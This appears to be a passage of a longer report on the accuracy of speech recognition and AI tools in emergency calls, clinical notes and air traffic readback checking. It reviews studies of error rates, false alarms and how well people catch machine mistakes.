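The best evidence on real emergency calls concerns cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. A dispatcher who recognises it can talk the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. Callers often describe it misleadingly, for instance by saying the patient is breathing when the patient is only gasping.

Researchers in Copenhagen tested software from the Danish company Corti that transcribes emergency calls and estimates whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (Blomberg, Folke et al., 2019) compares the software's results with what dispatchers recognised at the time, using recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were about cardiac arrests. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac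 Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg, Christensen et al., 2021) reports a follow-up randomised trial on live calls.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of cardiac arrests recognised, and specificity is the share of other calls correctly left alone.

| Study | Measure | Software | Dispatchers without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings (2019) | Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% |
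| Recordings (2019) | Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Recordings (2019) | Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Live calls (2021) | Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Live calls (2021) | Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |

The software found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and found them sooner. The small difference in specificity produces many false alarms because more than 99% of calls are about something else. On the 2014 recordings, the software would have caught about 107 more arrests than the dispatchers but raised roughly 1,600 more false alarms, or about 15 for each additional arrest. An ambulance service might accept these false alarms, since an unnecessary question about breathing takes a few seconds and a missed arrest is usually fatal.

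The 2019 study could not show whether dispatchers would act on an alert. In the 2021 trial, the software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an on-screen alert for a random half of the flagged calls and no alert for the rest.

| | Alert shown | No alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
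| Arrests recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval runs from 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But it found no clear evidence that the alerts improved the dispatchers' performance, even though the software was more sensitive than the dispatchers.

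One reason is that alerts could have helped with few arrests. Dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the software flagged, missing only 32. Alerts also couldn't help with arrests that the software missed. Only about one in eight flagged calls was a confirmed arrest, so dispatchers had good reason to trust their own judgment over the alerts. The trial doesn't show how much this distrust affected the results.

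### Diverting calls in Seattle

Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that Seattle's fire department has used Corti's software to listen to live medical calls since December 2023. When the software detects a call that seems minor, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance straight away. The department did not tell callers or the public.

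Corti and the department worked together before the prompts were introduced. Corti first tested cardiac-arrest detection on Seattle calls before the pandemic, and the two organisations signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019. The department then used the software to check completed calls, because its staff could review only a small share of them.

The Copenhagen results only weakly support the current use, because the mistakes have different consequences. Software that wrongly suspects a cardiac arrest gets the patient more attention than necessary, while software that wrongly suspects a minor complaint may send a seriously ill person to the slower service. The city's ambulance contractor runs the nurse line, and calls transferred there are exempt from the usual arrival standards. Some callers may wait hours for an ambulance, and Beekman found that the city wasn't tracking those waits. In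 2022, before the prompts began, a woman waited more than ten hours and was later found dead in her apartment. The prompts played no part in her case, but the same relaxed standards still apply.

A transcription error could cause a wrong prompt, just as it can get a flight level wrong. If the recogniser drops "chest" from "my chest hurts when I move my arm", the remaining words describe a sore arm. Nobody has published how often this happens in Seattle, or whether it happens more often to callers with particular accents.

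#### What the diversion figures mean

In a 2024 press release from Corti, the fire department's medical director credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later told Beekman that the increase was 32%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the same increase can include few or many callers who needed an ambulance. Suppose a service diverted 1,000 callers a year, of whom 10 (1%) needed an ambulance, and prompts raised the total to 1,320. If 1% of the extra callers also needed an ambulance, about 13 callers a year would be wrongly diverted. If the extra callers were borderline cases and 5% of them needed one, the number would be 26.

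The medical director had also hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but he told a symposium in 2025 that they hadn't. According to the symposium's report, he still said the work had "validated that this AI system can work" and wanted to extend it to more serious calls. The department told Beekman that it had no figures to share on whether the software improved outcomes for callers.

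#### Warnings and replies

The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) says a city technology officer warned in 2019, before the department used the software on live calls, that it could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but these "apparently went almost nowhere". EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the city to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. The warning about accents fits the evidence from other recognisers, though that evidence can't show whether Corti's has the same weakness.

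The fire department and Corti reply that a trained dispatcher makes every decision. Dispatchers may ignore a prompt without penalty. The fire chief repeated the point when the city council examined the system in September 2026. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that he described the prompts as a way to cope with rising call numbers but acknowledged a gap in how the department tracks calls. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) says officials are considering tracking ambulance waits.

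The fact that dispatchers make the decisions doesn't establish that the prompts are safe. The department introduced the prompts to change which calls dispatchers divert, and its medical director said that they had. Dispatchers hear the caller and may well reject a wrong prompt, but only a record of prompts, decisions and patients' outcomes would let anyone measure how often they do. The city has not reviewed the system under its surveillance ordinance. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary made partly with AI tools, says that UW Medicine is evaluating the system but has shared no results or timetable.

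### Translating a call

A caller who doesn't speak the call-taker's language normally has to wait for a telephone interpreter. Machine translation could start at once, and companies already sell it to emergency services. But no one appears to have published an independent test of it on real emergency calls, so its error rate on them is unknown.

The nearest independent evidence comes from written hospital instructions. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested 647 sentences doctors had written for patients going home. Google Translate translated 92% of them accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. The researchers judged that 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm.

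Accuracy can be much lower in languages with less training text. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021), native speakers judged translations of common instructions into seven languages. They found that 94% of the Spanish translations kept the original meaning, but only 55% of the Armenian ones did. One Armenian translation told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. A patient would recognize that as an error, but a translation that changed "twice a day" to "every two days" would look plausible.

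Both tests are several years old, and current language models may translate much better. But an emergency call is harder to translate than the hospital instructions, which were already typed, because a recogniser must first transcribe the speech. If the recogniser gets a critical phrase right 90% of the time and the translator correctly handles 95% of those phrases, both stages will be correct about 86% of the time. The system must also translate the call-taker's questions into the caller's language. Addresses are a particular danger because the system may translate a street name that it should leave unchanged.

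In principle, researchers could test this by playing recorded or acted calls through the system and having bilingual call-takers check the address, the main symptom, and whether the patient was awake and breathing. An average translation score would not be enough, for the same reason that WER isn't.

### Dictated notes

Doctors have dictated notes to speech recognisers for decades. Dictation is easier to transcribe than an emergency call because one trained speaker talks into a good microphone and can correct the result.

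*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes dictated by 144 doctors through each stage of correction. The recogniser produced a draft, a professional transcriptionist corrected it against the recording, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

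| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Share of errors judged clinically significant | Words per clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's draft | 7.4 | 5.7% | About 240 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 8.9% | About 2,800 |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 6.4% | About 5,200 |

The transcriptionist removed nearly all the errors, and the doctor's review removed about a quarter of what was left. Because the doctors started with a nearly clean note, the study doesn't show how many errors they would catch in the recogniser's draft. A hospital that drops the transcriptionist to save money therefore can't assume that its doctors will catch the errors a transcriptionist would have removed.

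Emergency departments have less time than most to correct dictated notes. In *Incidence of speech recognition errors in the emergency department*, Goss, Zhou and Weiner (2016) examined 100 notes that emergency doctors had dictated with speech recognition, and found errors in 71 and critical errors in 15. The recogniser they studied is about ten years old. A current one should make far fewer errors, but those that remain might be harder to notice because readers would expect fewer.

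### From dictation to conversation

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the note without dictation. A speech recogniser transcribes the conversation, then a language model selects the medically relevant parts and arranges them under headings. Patients don't choose their words for the record as a dictating doctor does. People interrupt, change their minds and answer questions with sounds that aren't quite words.

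Sounds such as "mm-hm" cause many recognition errors. Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023), in *"Mm-hm," "Uh-uh"*, tested two medical recognisers, from Google and Amazon, on 36 primary care visits. The overall WERs were 11.8% and 12.8%, but the rates for these sounds were 40.8% and 57.2%. When the sound conveyed clinical information, such as a "no" to a question about allergies, the rates were 94.7% and 98.7%. The overall WERs barely reflect these failures because such answers are rare. A language model that receives the doctor's question without the patient's answer must either leave the matter out or guess.

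#### Omissions, wrong facts and inventions

A drafted note can omit something the patient said, such as a penicillin allergy. It can also record a fact wrongly, for example by placing pain in the left knee when it was in the right, or invent one, such as a chest examination that never took place.

In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings of Physician-Patient Encounters*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had the model write three notes for each of 14 simulated consultations. The notes averaged 23.6 errors, of which 86% were omissions, 10.5% were additions and 3.2% were wrong facts. Many of the omissions may have been trivial, since the researchers checked the notes against a detailed list of what was said. The notes also varied between attempts, and only about 53% of the items were correct in all three.

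A larger evaluation from 2025 gives a better idea of how serious the errors are. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians compare 450 notes with the consultation transcripts. An error counted as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Type of error | Number found | Rate | Major errors | Major errors per 100 notes |
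|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the note without support in the transcript | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 84 | 19 |
| Relevant sentence missing from the note | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 286 | 64 |

Unsupported sentences were more likely than omissions to be major errors (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many major errors. Omissions are also harder for a doctor to catch, because nothing on the screen shows what is missing and the doctor has to remember it from the consultation.

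About 43% of the unsupported sentences were fabrications, and about 30% were negation errors, in which a statement was affirmative in the transcript but negative in the note, or the reverse. A doctor who looks only for strange additions could easily miss these reversals.

These rates come from many versions of the software, some deliberately experimental, so they don't describe a finished product. They also leave out speech recognition errors. The clinicians treated the transcript as correct, so if it had the wrong drug and the note repeated it, they would have counted the note as accurate.

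#### Comparison with people

Notes written by people contain errors too. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compares an ambient scribe's notes on 97 recorded visits with notes that clinical experts wrote from the same recordings. The specialists who reviewed the notes did not know which were which. Unsupported statements appeared in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the experts'. The scribe's notes were more thorough but less concise, and the reviewers preferred them overall, by 47% to 39%.

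The experts' 20% error rate helps interpret the scribe's, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary doctors make errors, because the experts worked from a recording of somebody else's consultation. A doctor writing from memory at the end of the day would probably leave out more, but would also know about things the microphone couldn't record, such as a rash.

The reviewers preferred the scribe's notes even though more of them contained unsupported statements, so a clinic that chooses a product by asking doctors which notes they prefer may not get the most accurate one.

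#### A trial in ordinary clinics

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) report one of the first randomised trials of ambient scribes. They assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no scribe. Doctors with a scribe used it in only about 30% of visits. Relative to the control group, Nabla reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5%. The 1.7% reduction with DAX Copilot was too small to distinguish from chance.

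Doctors in both scribe groups said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild safety event. These results are only partly reassuring because no one compared all the notes with recordings, so the trial counted only errors that a doctor noticed. A doctor who reads each draft carefully will report more errors than one who signs without reading, even though the second doctor's patients are at greater risk.

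The small time savings also matter for safety, because a clinic that expects large savings may leave too little time for careful checking. Doctors chose when to use the scribe and may have avoided it for complicated visits, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform in those.

#### Paramedics' notes in Seattle

Seattle's fire department began a trial of a similar tool, Corti Assistant, in August 2026. It is separate from the prompts on 911 calls. It transcribes the conversation between a paramedic and a patient, and a language model then extracts items such as blood pressure and medicines. Recording is much harder in the back of an ambulance or a crowded living room than in a consulting room, because there are sirens, and relatives and several responders talk at once.

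According to the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), paramedics still take their own notes, which count as the "source of truth". They correct the transcript before the language model processes it, check the items it extracts, and copy them into the medical record by hand. Patients can refuse transcription. The city published this assessment within weeks of the trial's start, whereas the 911 prompts had been running for more than two years without a comparable public review.

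According to the assessment, both the transcription and the language model may create inaccurate records. But it gives no error rate and sets no required accuracy for the tool, although the form calls for metrics. The department expects the tool to correct the spelling of medicines, which would help if a paramedic had misspelled the right drug. If the recogniser got the name wrong, though, the correction could produce the name of a different drug, which would be harder to spot than a garbled word.

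The paramedics' handwritten notes are also a poor check on one of the tool's main intended benefits. The department introduced the software partly to record exactly when someone took a pulse or blood pressure, because paramedics usually estimate these times afterwards. But if the software's time differs from the one in the note, the note's time officially counts as correct.

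## Catching errors before they do harm

A speech recogniser can flag words it has probably got wrong, and a separate program can compare a pilot's readback with the controller's instruction. A person may still notice a mistake that both miss. The automatic checks also withhold some correct messages or raise false alarms.

### Confidence scores

A recogniser calculates a probability for everything it outputs, so software can produce a confidence score with almost no extra computation. With an encoder-decoder such as Whisper, the simplest score for a word is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "niner" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its confidence is 0.72. A recogniser that keeps several candidate transcripts can instead add up the probabilities of the candidates that contain the word.

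The way the software combines the words' confidence scores matters. Suppose the four words of "Lufthansa three two one" have scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97. Their average is 0.88, which makes the callsign look reliable. But their product is 0.54, so if errors are independent, the callsign has only about an even chance of being completely right.

Radar data can also change the confidence score. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the recognised callsign is "speed bird two alfa four", but the only similar callsign on radar is BAW3A4. The software treats BAW3A4 as the intended callsign and lowers its confidence score, which the paper calls the plausibility value.

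### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the recogniser is right. For example, about 90% of the callsigns with a confidence of 90% should be correct. Researchers check this by sorting outputs into groups with similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here N is the total number of outputs and n_b is the number in group b. Suppose 700 callsigns have an average confidence of 95% but only 90% are right, and 300 have an average confidence of 70% but only 50% are right. The gaps are 5 and 20 points, so the weighted average is 9.5 points.

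A confidence score can be calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. If a recogniser gets 90% of callsigns right and gives every callsign a confidence of 90%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the wrong callsigns have the same score as the right ones.

Developers can correct general overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. With two candidates and T set to 2, odds of nine to one become three to one, so the confidence falls from 90% to 75%, but the order of the candidates stays the same. Developers choose T using recordings with correct transcripts, so the correction may fail at an airport with different voices or more static.

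A recogniser can make confident mistakes on unfamiliar speech because it has to divide all its probability among the texts it can write. If a controller names a waypoint that wasn't in the training data, the recogniser may give most of that probability to a common English phrase.

Whisper's "no speech" probability can work badly on noise. In tests by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, making its threshold stricter barely reduced the amount of invented text.

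There is little evidence about calibration on air traffic radio. Helmke and colleagues use plausibility values to discard doubtful commands, but their papers on readback checking don't report how often commands with a given value were correct. An air traffic service would have to measure this itself, separately for controllers and pilots and for clear and noisy calls.

### When the system should stay silent

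Rejection means that the system outputs nothing when its confidence is below a threshold. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a blank. If a wrong callsign does C times as much harm as a missing one, the system should show a callsign only when its probability p of being right satisfies

$$(1-p)\,C<1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{1}{C}$$

If a wrong callsign is 20 times as harmful as a blank, the confidence threshold for showing a callsign is 95%. This threshold only works if the confidence scores are calibrated. If callsigns with a confidence of 95% are right only 80% of the time, showing one does four times as much expected harm as leaving it blank.

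A threshold also removes correct answers. Suppose a recogniser gets 970 of 1,000 callsigns right, and a threshold rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones and 100 of the right ones. The screen then shows 870 correct callsigns and 10 wrong ones, and the other 120 are missing. The error rate falls from 3% to 1%, but controllers see about 10% fewer correct callsigns.

Two European trials made this trade-off differently. *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of Madrid airspace in which software highlighted the aircraft that was speaking or being addressed, but only if it had recognised the complete callsign and found it in the flight plans. The designers expected to recognise between 50% and 85% of callsigns in return for almost no errors, and the system never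 highlighted the wrong aircraft. The second trial, a simulation of Vienna approach control, aimed to recognise more than 97% of callsigns with an error rate below 1%, and its error rate was 0.6%.

The two controllers in the Madrid trial said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight if it meant fewer blanks. Their preference helps indicate whether people will use the system, but it is weak evidence about safety because a controller notices every blank and may not notice every wrong highlight.

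Rejection causes a further problem in an alarm system, where the absence of an alert can mean either that the software found no error or that it couldn't recognize the words. A controller who sees no alert may assume the readback was correct when the software never checked it. A separate symbol for "not checked" would avoid this confusion.

### How software checks a readback

To catch readback errors, software only has to check whether the pilot repeated what the controller said, without knowing what the controller should have said. The HAAWAII project developed the best-documented system, for controllers in Iceland and London.

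The software transcribes both speakers, then extracts each instruction as a callsign, a command type, a value and any conditions. It compares these fields instead of the exact words because correct readbacks are often worded differently. A controller may give a frequency as "one one eight decimal seven zero zero" and the pilot may answer "one eighteen seven". The pilot may also change the order, such as by putting the callsign last, or say "speed" where the controller said "reduce".

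Next, the software compares the two sets of instructions. In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues describe a program that keeps a separate status for each aircraft. When a controller gives an instruction, the status becomes "expecting readback". The pilot's answer changes it to "correct" or "error". If no complete answer arrives within a set time, such as 30 seconds, the status becomes "missing".

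This simple version classifies only about 85 to 90% of exchanges correctly. It fails, for example, when the wrong aircraft answers, or when the pilot says "say again" or asks whether another level is available. The project therefore added rules for requests, repetitions and corrections.

The last step is the alert. If a controller clears a flight to level 370 and the pilot reads back 380, the 2021 design immediately shows a yellow light. The light turns red only if the controller does not correct the pilot within a few seconds, and it goes out after a correction.

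Designers also have to decide which differences matter. HAAWAII and the international controllers' federation agreed to treat a missing unit, such as "flight level" or "knots", as a readback error. But in recordings from three air traffic services, 26% to 42% of pilots' transmissions left out the unit, so this rule would have produced at least one alert per minute.

### HAAWAII's results

*Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, a project summary on the European Commission's CORDIS portal, reports that the system detected over 80% of readback errors with a false alarm rate below 20%. The detection rate applies to live traffic, but that false alarm rate comes from a laboratory test in which most of the readbacks were deliberately wrong.

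The live recordings, made between July and September 2020, contained 7.7 hours of speech from Icelandic en-route control. Helmke and colleagues grouped the transmissions into 2,200 exchanges and identified 87 readback errors. They then ran the checker with different amounts of human help.

| Input to the checker | Errors detected, out of 87 | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
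| Instructions checked by people | 84 | 19 | 18% |
| Human transcripts, instructions extracted by software | 82 | 113 | 58% |
| Recognised speech, rules only | 72 | 163 | 69% |
| Recognised speech, neural network only | 37 | 133 | 78% |
| Recognised speech, rules and neural network | 71 | 145 | 67% |

The full system detected 82% of the errors, but two-thirds of its alerts were false. Most of the false alerts came from errors in extracting the instructions. Even with perfect transcripts, 113 false alerts would have remained, so a better recogniser alone wouldn't solve the problem. In one case, the software failed to correctly extract either the controller's instruction to cross a waypoint at a certain time or the pilot's repetition of it.

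The 82% may be slightly too high. Software first searched the exchanges for possible errors and people then checked the candidates, so any error the software missed is not among the 87.

The laboratory test used 76 pairs of instructions and readbacks spoken by six Icelandic controllers in May 2022. The system again detected 82% of the errors, and only 13% of its alerts (6 of 48) were false. That published rate is much better than the one for the live recordings, but 51 of the 76 laboratory readbacks were wrong by design, so only 25 could cause a false alert. The system wrongly flagged 6 of those 25 (24%), compared with about 7% of the exchanges without an error in the live recordings.

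### Why most alerts are false

As in the earthquake and flood example, the share of alerts that are real depends on how common real cases are. If r is the share of readbacks that contain an error, d the share of errors detected and f the share of correct readbacks wrongly flagged, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are real}=\frac{r\,d}{r\,d+(1-r)\,f}$$

Suppose 1 readback in 100 is wrong, and the software detects 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct readbacks. Out of 10,000 readbacks, 100 are wrong and the software catches 80 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 80 of the 278 alerts (29%) identify real errors.

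Errors were more common in the Icelandic recordings, at about 4% of exchanges, but the software also flagged correct exchanges more often. As a result, 33% of its alerts were real, close to the figure in the example. If only 1% of exchanges contained an error, about 11% of the same software's alerts would be real.

Reducing false alerts requires very few wrong extractions. For their 2021 paper, Helmke and colleagues assumed that a readback error occurs in 2% of commands and that any wrongly extracted command triggers a false alert. With E_c and E_p as the extraction error rates for controllers and pilots, the combined rate is

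$$E=E_c+E_p-E_c\,E_p$$

One estimate is based on the best results then available for controllers, with 92% of commands recognised and 0.6% wrong, and on assumed rates of 85% and 2% for pilots. At those rates, the system would detect 78% of readback errors, but 62% of its alerts would be false. To get the share of false alerts below 10%, the combined error rate would have to be below about 0.2%. The recognition rate matters much less, because a missed command causes no false alert. A system that recognised only half of the command pairs could still meet the target if it almost never got one wrong.

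Rejecting doubtful commands is therefore a sensible strategy for a readback checker. Helmke and colleagues also suggest running several recognisers and raising an alert only when they all agree on what both people said. This would help less if the recognisers tended to make the same mistakes.

#### How many alerts would help?

A correct alert is only useful if the controller has missed the error or would have noticed it too late. Helmke and colleagues call their 82% detection rate very high because controllers in older studies of approach and tower control detected only 50 to 63% of readback errors. But the Icelandic recordings come from en-route control, where a 1993 study found that controllers caught 90%.

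About 19 of the errors in the Icelandic recordings (about 22%) went uncorrected. If the software detected these as often as the rest, about 16 of its 216 alerts, or one in 14, would have been for errors that controllers had not corrected. *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII* (Jameel and Helmke, 2023) puts the share of undetected readback errors at 40 to 60%, so the benefit could be larger elsewhere.

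Some uncorrected errors don't need attention. Half of the 87 errors were missing readbacks. Helmke and colleagues point out that a controller might accept a slightly wrong speed, and that a pilot who reads back the wrong frequency will usually correct the mistake, but a wrong flight level or turn may need immediate action. They counted errors "according to the book" and say that simulations with controllers are needed to decide which errors should trigger an alert.

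### Language models as readback checkers

Recent studies use language models to compare the controller's instruction with the pilot's readback. Most of them test on written text with artificial errors, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with HAAWAII's results on live speech.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, started with real Chinese air traffic communications that trained controllers had transcribed. Because real mistakes are scarce, they altered correct readbacks to make incorrect, incomplete and non-standard ones. A small classifier first suggests a label for each exchange. Software then finds similar labelled examples, and a language model extracts and compares the important values before choosing the final label. The system can also label an exchange "unknown" when it doesn't look like a readback.

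SCOPE classified 91.05% of the exchanges correctly. Deng and colleagues also report that it corrected 96.63% of the faulty readbacks. This task is easier than it sounds, because the software only has to copy the controller's instruction and move the callsign to the end, without working out what the pilot meant to say.

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested language models on 1,000 constructed readbacks, 100 of each of ten types. The types included wrong altitudes, confused callsigns, missing conditions and correct readbacks with harmless filler words. Without examples or further training, six models classified between 71% and 79% of the readbacks correctly. Labelling every readback as erroneous would have scored 70%, since 700 of the 1,000 contained an error.

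Three small models did much better after fine-tuning, reaching 93 to 95% accuracy. But Chang and colleagues constructed the training and test readbacks in the same way, so part of the gain may come from learning the patterns this produced. If 1 readback in 100 were wrong in live use, a checker that was right 95% of the time on both correct and faulty readbacks would still be wrong in about 84% of its alerts.

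The models also had to rate how dangerous each error was. GPT-4o mini underrated the danger in 459 cases, about two-thirds of the faulty readbacks. Qwen-plus did so in only 49, although the two models were almost equally accurate at judging whether a readback was correct. Fine-tuning did not always help here. Llama 3.1 underrated 31 readbacks before fine-tuning and 80 afterwards, probably because the untuned model rated nearly everything as dangerous.

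Missing conditions were among the hardest errors to catch. If a controller says "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" and the pilot reads it back without "after RIVER", most of the words still match, but the aircraft may climb too early.

Good results on artificial errors do not always carry over to live speech. HAAWAII's own neural network detected 98.1% of the errors in a generated test set but only 43% of those in the live recordings. Part of the drop occurred because the network learned to detect wrong values, while many of the real errors were missing readbacks. The rest probably comes from recognition errors and phrasing that the generated examples lacked. SCOPE and the models that Chang and colleagues tested may also do worse on live speech.

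The closest test of a language model on real radio traffic is the study at Allegheny County Airport by Luvini and colleagues. A much smaller share of the model's alerts were false than in HAAWAII's live test, but there were only 12 violations to find, which is too few to show that language models have solved the problem.

### The SESAR safety assessment

European rules require a safety assessment before an air traffic service introduces new technology. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues carried one out for SESAR, the European research programme on air traffic management. Their assessment covers software that highlights callsigns, lists controllers' commands and enters those commands into the label beside each aircraft on the radar screen, but it doesn't cover readback alerts.

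The team went through each use step by step with experts and identified eight hazards. The table lists the main requirements for limiting each one.

| Hazard | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Callsign or command appears late | Callsign within 1 second; other output within 2 seconds for 99.9% of controllers' transmissions |
| No aircraft highlighted when a pilot speaks | Highlight the aircraft once the callsign is recognised |
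| No aircraft highlighted when a controller speaks | The same |
| Wrong aircraft highlighted when a pilot speaks | Below 5% of pilots' commands wrong; no highlight at low confidence |
| Wrong aircraft highlighted when a controller speaks | Below 2.5% of controllers' commands wrong; no highlight at low confidence |
| Controller's command missed | Above 85% of commands recognised; manual entry possible |
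| Wrong command shown | Below 2.5% of commands wrong; controller can correct or reject it |
| Command shown for the wrong aircraft | Below 2.5% of commands wrong; existing monitoring tools |

SESAR's method then assigns each hazard to a severity class, which sets how often the hazard may occur. The limits are one accident per billion flight hours, one serious incident per million, one major incident per 100,000 and one significant incident per 1,000. Events with no immediate effect on safety have no limit.

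The system's designers, safety experts and three controllers judged the severity of the eight hazards in a workshop. They concluded that none had a significant effect on safety, because controllers could correct the output and already had other monitoring tools. The required error rates are therefore based on what controllers need to do their work, not on a calculation of accident risk.

The conclusion that the hazard is minor depends heavily on controllers noticing the system's mistakes. According to the assessment, a controller who sees the wrong aircraft highlighted may give that aircraft an instruction and change its path. Three people in a workshop can't establish how often controllers would notice such mistakes.

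The 2.5% limit would also be far too loose for readback checking. If 2% of commands lead to a readback error, a recogniser with that limit's error rate would produce more false alerts from controllers' speech alone than there are real readback errors.

### Do people correct the machine?

The Vienna simulation measured how well controllers catch speech recognition errors. Twelve controllers each handled two 35-minute runs with speech recognition and two without. In the runs with recognition, the software filled in the radar labels, and controllers could accept, change or reject each entry. If they did nothing for ten seconds, the system accepted it.

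The software entered 92.5% of the relevant commands correctly and 2.4% wrongly, and missed the rest. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report that controllers fixed only about half of the wrong and missing entries, leaving 219 of 6,400 commands (3.4%) wrong or missing on the labels.

Manual entry was still worse. Without speech recognition, 617 of 6,320 commands were wrong or missing, which is 9.8%, although the paper gives 11.6%. Speech recognition cut the share of faulty entries by about two-thirds, even though controllers left many of the software's mistakes uncorrected.

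The total combines wrong and missing entries, which makes the safety benefit harder to judge because wrong entries are more difficult to notice. A wrong flight level could also cause other software that relies on the labels to issue a false warning or suppress a real one.

Controllers in the Frankfurt trials left errors uncorrected when they knew the pilot had heard the instruction, and those in Vienna may have done the same, so the results don't show how many errors controllers failed to notice. Automatic acceptance makes this harder to determine, because the record looks the same whether a controller checked an entry or never looked at it. Requiring a click to accept each entry would solve that problem but would bring back some of the work the software is meant to save.

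#### Workload

In the Vienna runs, controllers spent 12,700 seconds updating the labels by hand without speech recognition, about a quarter of the total time, and 405 seconds with it. These figures measure clicking and probably leave out the time spent reading the automatic entries, so the real saving is likely less than 31-fold. Controllers also rated their workload lower with speech recognition, and a secondary test of workload showed a significant improvement.

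In Madrid, the average workload rating fell from 9.1 to 7.9 on a 20-point scale, but only two controllers took part. They said the software missed too many callsigns for them to rely on it.

Lower workload can improve safety by giving controllers more time to listen to readbacks. It can also make them less careful with the software's output, as Ohneiser and colleagues noticed in their tower simulation. The Vienna controllers said the software didn't increase the potential for human error, but they couldn't have reported mistakes they missed.

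The runs with speech recognition totalled only 14 hours, too short to reveal rare failures or show how people behave after months with a system that is usually right. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study long-term use or test background noise, accents and radio interference beyond what occurred in the trials. Their conclusion that the technology doesn't increase safety risks is therefore too broad. The results support using it to fill in labels under similar conditions, with further tests before live use.

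Evidence from other fields also suggests that human review doesn't reliably catch errors. Doctors removed only about a quarter of the errors that remained in notes after transcriptionists had corrected them, and alerts had no clear effect on how many cardiac arrests Copenhagen dispatchers recognised.

### Products announced in 2026

The German company Rohde & Schwarz has put these functions into a product, CERTIUM AI, which it developed with DLR and presented at the Airspace World trade fair in Lisbon in 2026. According to the Finnish electronics news site ETN, the system transcribes radio traffic and extracts callsigns, altitude clearances and runway instructions. It can update radar labels and flight data automatically, and it alerts controllers when a readback differs from the instruction.

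ETN gives no accuracy figures for CERTIUM AI. DLR's HAAWAII results are the closest public evidence, but they are several years old and CERTIUM AI may use quite different software. An air traffic service considering the product would need to know how many readback errors it detects, how many alerts it raises per hour of live traffic, and how many of those alerts are false.

Archer's ZEE, which has no published accuracy figures, is for pilots. A pilot who missed part of an instruction could read it on the screen before answering. But if the text contains the wrong flight level, it could lead a pilot who heard correctly to read back that level instead. The controller would then have to catch an error that the software introduced.
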